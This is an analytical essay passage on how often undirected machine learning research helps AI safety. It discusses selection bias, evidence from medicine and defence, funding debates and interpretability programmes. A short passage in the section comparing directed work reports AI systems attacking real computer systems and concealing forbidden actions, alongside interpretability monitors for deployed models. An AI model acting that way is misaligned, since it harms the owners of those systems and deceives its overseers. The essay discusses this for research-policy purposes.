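### Cases chosen for their outcome

A hit rate estimated from remembered examples will be too high if failures are forgotten more often than successes. Suppose someone remembers four successes and six failures, which gives a rate of 40%. If researchers pursued another 190 lines in the same period that all failed and were forgotten, the actual rate is 2%.

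The size of the error depends on how much more often people write about successes. If they write up a share $a$ of the successes and a share $b$ of the failures, then

$$\text{odds among the cases people write up} = \frac{a}{b} \times \text{true odds}$$

In the example, people remember all four successes but only six of the 196 failures, or about 3%. A success is about 33 times as likely to be remembered as a failure, so the odds of success appear to be 4 to 6 when they are actually 4 to 196.

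Saliency maps, generalization bounds, the kernel and the methods for unfamiliar inputs have the opposite bias. They were chosen as case studies because most of the expected help did not arrive, so a hit rate calculated from them would be close to zero whatever the true rate is. Adding word embeddings does not correct this bias, because they were chosen as a comparison only because they succeeded.

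Even a random sample of this size would give only a very rough estimate of the hit rate. If the true rate were 45%, five randomly chosen lines of research would all fail about one time in twenty. If four of ten randomly chosen lines succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 74%.

The missing cases also differ from the famous ones. Researchers tested saliency maps thoroughly because many people used them. A method that its inventors drop after two papers is rarely refuted carefully, so nobody learns whether it failed or just went out of fashion. An unbiased count would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every paper at one conference in one year.

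### Units, deadlines and standards

Even with a complete list, the hit rate would depend on what one counts. Suppose there were 20 research lines, two of which helped.

| Unit | Total | Counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research lines | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Papers | 10,000 | 60 that safety work used | 0.6% |
| Money | $500 million | $100 million spent on the two lines | 20% |

All of these figures are correct. A student choosing a field may care about the first, a journal editor about the second and a government about the third. The number of research lines also depends partly on judgment. Generalization bounds could count as one failure, or as two failures and a partial success if bounds based on the class of models, on norms and on compression are treated separately.

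The deadline for counting a result as helpful matters as much. A count in 2016 would have recorded word embeddings as no help to safety, but researchers who steer language models were citing them in 2023. The random-label experiments had their second use after about two years. Any count made now is unfair to recent lines of research, which have had little time to prove useful. But a long deadline is also a problem for safety, because a result that arrives after people depend on dangerous systems may be too late to help.

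The hit rate can be very high or very low depending on what counts as having helped. If citations by safety researchers were enough, almost every famous line of research would count. Word embeddings count if safety experiments have to rely on the idea, but not if a safeguard on a deployed system has to depend on it. Deep ensembles are harder to classify because they are useful in practice, but the people who make AI systems safe might not have to change anything if ensembles stopped working.

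### A low rate with a few large payoffs

Research with a low hit rate can still be a good investment. Suppose a programme funds 200 lines of research, each costing one unit, and only four of them help. Three are worth 10 units each and the fourth is worth 1,000, so the programme returns 1,030 units on the 200 it spent. A second programme also funds 200 lines at the same cost, and 80 of them help, but each success is worth only two units. Its hit rate is 20 times as high, but it returns only 160 units, which is less than it spent.

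The first programme would be very hard to evaluate from a sample. An auditor who examined 20 of its lines at random would have a 90% chance of missing the one that mattered. An auditor who missed it would find an average return of about 3 units for a cost of 20.

This is a fair reason to distrust small samples, but it can excuse any record of failure, since supporters can always say the big payoff is still to come. The argument needs some evidence that payoffs of the required size exist. Word embeddings and the random-label experiments don't provide it, because they have helped safety only modestly so far.

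The average return may also be the wrong figure for a safety funder. Companies and universities pay for most undirected machine learning research and would continue without the funder's money. The funder needs to know the value of the extra work its money would pay for, which could be far below the average if the most promising projects already have funding.

### Counts from medicine and weapons research

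Other fields have tried to measure the hit rate of research, and the most useful attempt for this question is *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), by Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues. They collected 101 articles, published between 1979 and 1983 in six major basic science journals, that clearly stated that the technology under study promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then looked for randomized trials and clinical use of those technologies over the following two decades.

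| What happened by about 2003 | Number of the 101 |
|---|---|
| At least one published randomized trial | 27 |
| At least one trial with a favourable result | 19 |
| In licensed clinical use | 5 |
| In wide clinical use | 1 |

The design avoids the worst selection problem because the articles were selected for what they promised, regardless of how things turned out. It measures the first of the two rates, the one for research that people expected to help. That rate depends heavily on the standard for success, and for the same 101 findings it is either 27% or 1%.

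A promise in a journal article is a weak forecast, though, because scientists have good reason to mention possible cures when they describe their results and suffer little if they are wrong. Safety researchers who had nothing to gain from saliency maps or the neural tangent kernel may have chosen more carefully, but they may also have known less about the methods than the inventors did.

Medicine also has famous examples of the second kind of hit. In *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?*, Greek and Greek (2010) argue against animal experiments that have no medical goal, but they readily accept that undirected physics and chemistry gave medicine X-rays, CT scans and MRI. These may have done more for patients than most of the 101 promising findings. But this is a list of successes, without a count of all the undirected research that was tried, so it doesn't give a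 hit rate.

In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps worked backward from major advances in treating the heart and lungs to the earlier papers that had made them possible. They found that about 40% of those papers had no clinical aim, and supporters of basic research have relied on the figure ever since. According to Greek and Greek, Jonathan Grant and colleagues got between 2% and 21% when they tried to repeat the study for a different area of medicine.

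Studies of weapons and civilian technology disagreed even more sharply. Project Hindsight, a US Defense Department study published in *Science* in 1967, traced the research behind modern weapons systems. It concluded that directed research improved technology far more effectively than undirected research, to which it attributed only about 0.3% of the important steps. A year later TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation, examined five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder. It classed about 70% of the key steps as research without a practical mission.

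Much of the conflict comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight mostly stopped at about 1945, some 20 years before the study. TRACES went back around 50 years, so it included the older science that the later engineering depended on. The teams also chose different inventions and had to judge which steps were important and what the scientists had been aiming at. The sponsors' interests may also have influenced the results. Hindsight, run by the department that buys weapons, found purposeful research more useful, while TRACES, done for an agency that funds basic science, found the opposite.

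These three studies started from successes and measured what share of the contributing research was undirected. They did not measure a hit rate, which is the share of undirected research that contributed to a success. Suppose 500 papers lie behind a group of medical advances and 200 of them, or 40%, had no clinical aim. The 40% would be the same whether scientists published 20,000 papers with no clinical aim in the period or 200,000, but the hit rate would be 1% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

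The medical count of 2003 has the right form, but its numbers should not be applied to AI safety. A treatment has to pass trials and get a licence, which gives medicine a clear endpoint that safety research lacks. Testing an idea on a neural network can take days, while a clinical trial takes years, so machine learning should find its failures sooner. But the human body did not change between 1979 and 2003, while a method that worked on the image networks of 2015 may not apply to the language models of 2026.

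Undirected machine learning research is also broader than basic science, since much of it is engineering that companies fund to improve their products. The general pattern in the medical result is the part most likely to apply to machine learning. Many promising findings do well in an early test, but very few end up in regular use.

### The dispute over impact stories

In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the arguments for how interpretability could make AI safer and found most of them weak. Richard Ngo objected that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits.

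Ngo thought alignment researchers spent too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they wanted and too little working forwards from what they could investigate. He thought most machine learning researchers had the opposite fault. He recommended looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give quick feedback. He argued that demanding anything more concrete would have ruled out nearly all great science.

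Segerie replied that this argument would justify any research direction. He saw no way to judge an agenda except to examine it in detail and list its main difficulties. He did not want interpretability research to stop, but he thought other work was neglected, such as preventing the development of dangerous systems. Ngo answered that Segerie had listed these alternatives without arguing much for them, and Segerie conceded this about his governance and coordination proposals. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably going into interpretability.

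Segerie's argument about history is more convincing. Electricity and astronomy are successes that everyone remembers, but the list omits whatever else fascinated people in Galileo's time and led nowhere. Still, there is little reason to trust detailed scrutiny to pick winners either, since in 2016 it might well have ruled out word embeddings.

Quick feedback seems worth having because it exposes failures sooner, a reason Ngo did not stress. Researchers could test invariant risk minimization with clear experiments, and they learned in about a year that it had failed. Saliency maps had no accepted test, and researchers placed hope in them for five years before their failure became clear. A funder who insists on quick feedback may not see a larger share of projects succeed, but can afford to try more of them.

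Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in 2022 that deep learning is mostly engineering and that its theories give little guidance. Every year, new papers offered explanations of why neural networks generalize, but the question stayed open. They wrote that even doctoral students studying the theory would admit it had not yet produced insights that anyone could act on. They compared this with computer vision in the 1980s, when many very able people treated object recognition as an applied mathematics problem. Those researchers did not solve it, and later methods made much of their work unnecessary.

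Hendrycks and Woodside also argued that people often cannot explain why a deep learning method works even after it has succeeded, and that predicting the effects of a proposed project is harder still. They concluded that researchers take a large risk when they spend years making AI more capable to reach one particular safety result. They suggested rejecting clearly unrealistic projects and otherwise relying on the researcher's track record.

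They also advised building things that stay useful when methods change. They thought someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented a technique that would still matter in 2022, but could have created a lasting dataset or trained people who became professors.

The failed lines of research partly support this. DomainBed, the distorted test images and the habit of comparing an explanation with a random control are among the clearest examples of work that lasted. Word embeddings fit the claim less well. The models of 2013 are long obsolete, and Hendrycks and Woodside considered almost all language techniques from before 2018 irrelevant, but the idea that a concept can be a direction carried over to the models that replaced them.

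### The case for theory in 2026

Simon and colleagues answer several common arguments for giving up on a theory of deep learning. One is that decades of effort have failed to produce such a theory. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that there is now far more to measure, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Another is that we should wait for AI to explain itself. They reply that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory that humans can follow, unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves.

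They expect theory to help safety mainly through interpretability. Interpretability researchers rely on assumptions that nobody has fully justified, for example that concepts correspond to directions, or that a mechanism sits in a particular part of the model. A mathematical account of training might establish when these assumptions hold. This is a more modest case than the one made for the neural tangent kernel, but it can still fail in the same way if the theory can be solved only by leaving out the features that interpretability researchers want to understand.

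The same paper lists ten open problems that its authors expect a theory to solve within the next decade. One is to define precisely the features that networks learn, and another is to determine whether, and in what sense, training favours simple functions. The list is useful even if the forecast is wrong, because someone in 2036 can check the forecast against problems chosen in advance.

Jesse Hoogland makes the historical case more directly in his talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025), where he compares AI with the steam engine, which engineers needed to understand scientifically to prevent disasters. He favours singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. It tries to relate the structure of the data to the structure that forms inside a model. The analogy gives a reason to want such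 a theory, but engineers did get a good theory of steam engines, so the analogy is little evidence of whether one will arrive for neural networks in time.

### Public money for learning theory

Governments and companies have nonetheless begun to fund theory in the hope that it will help alignment. The Alignment Project, the international fund that supports Scientist AI, is led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and made awards to over 60 projects in its first round, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. Learning theory is one of the fields it supports. The fund says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it chose to concentrate on areas it thinks the safety community underrates.

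This is directed research, even where the mathematics is the same as in undirected work. Every project must help either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt or to design systems that do not attempt them, the two challenges set out in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The fund also made applicants explain how their work would have an impact. More than 800 applied, and the 101 on the shortlist worked with UK AISI to sharpen their theory of change before outside experts reviewed the full proposals.

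The questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* suggest that the fund has learned from many of the earlier disappointments. *Learning Theory* notes that training data does not determine a model's behaviour on most inputs, so that behaviour depends on the preferences built into training. It says that current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs are mostly devised afterwards, when a quantitative theory should have predicted the failures. It also warns that arguments about average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states.

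Some of the questions closely resemble the old hopes. One is which training methods make a model more likely to behave helpfully or deceptively, which is what alignment researchers wanted to learn from the neural tangent kernel. Another is whether a PAC-Bayes or compression bound can be found for the chance that some jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, still works after the model has checked its own answer. An ordinary bound would cover only prompts drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, but attackers choose their own prompts, so a useful bound would need new assumptions about what an attacker can do.

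In one funded project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are developing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, rather than analysing standard training. This might make it easier to predict what kind of solution training will find. They plan to test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether the predictability gives them practical control, for example by letting them steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions. Most of the failed lines of research had no early test of whether their results gave practical control.

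The fund has also created something close to a proper sample. It has a fixed list of projects, each with an impact story written before the results, and another 41 shortlisted proposals that it turned down, some of which may go ahead with other money. If someone checked all of them after ten years against a standard chosen now, they would have a real hit rate for directed theory. The estimate would still be rough, because six successes among 60 projects would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 21%.

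### A comparison with directed work

A low hit rate for undirected research would be a reason to prefer directed research only if directed research did better. The most prominent directed programme of recent years, run by Anthropic's interpretability team, has had a mixed record. The team long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact to produce behaviour. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it had moved much of its effort to work likely to affect safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

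One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The others have more to do with demand. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. AI systems, including Anthropic's, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been easier to develop. Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

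Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for problems it could work on directly, using experiments to measure progress.

Two leading teams that wanted to make AI safer therefore changed course after disappointing results, much as an undirected field might. But they kept their staff and tools working on safety, and at Anthropic the work has reached systems in use. None of the undirected lines applied its own results to safety; someone outside the field had to notice what was useful and adapt it, as Adebayo and colleagues did with the random labels. Much of the advantage of directed work may lie in that step. If so, paying more people to search undirected research for things that safety work can use would be a cheaper way to raise its hit rate.

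The verdict on full understanding is disputed. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same units. The best-known example was a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had also found almost no interpretable units in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image network the field studied early on. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary faults in the network's design and to weak tools. With the same model size and training data, but with improvements that other engineers had made for unrelated reasons, 99–100% of the units in that layer became easy to interpret.

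Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and a unit that is easy to describe may still do something the description leaves out. If the hypothesis holds up, it would have been too early in 2026 to count the ambitious programme as a failure. The improvements that rescued it would also be an unexpected hit for undirected research, since the engineers who made them only wanted deep networks to learn better.
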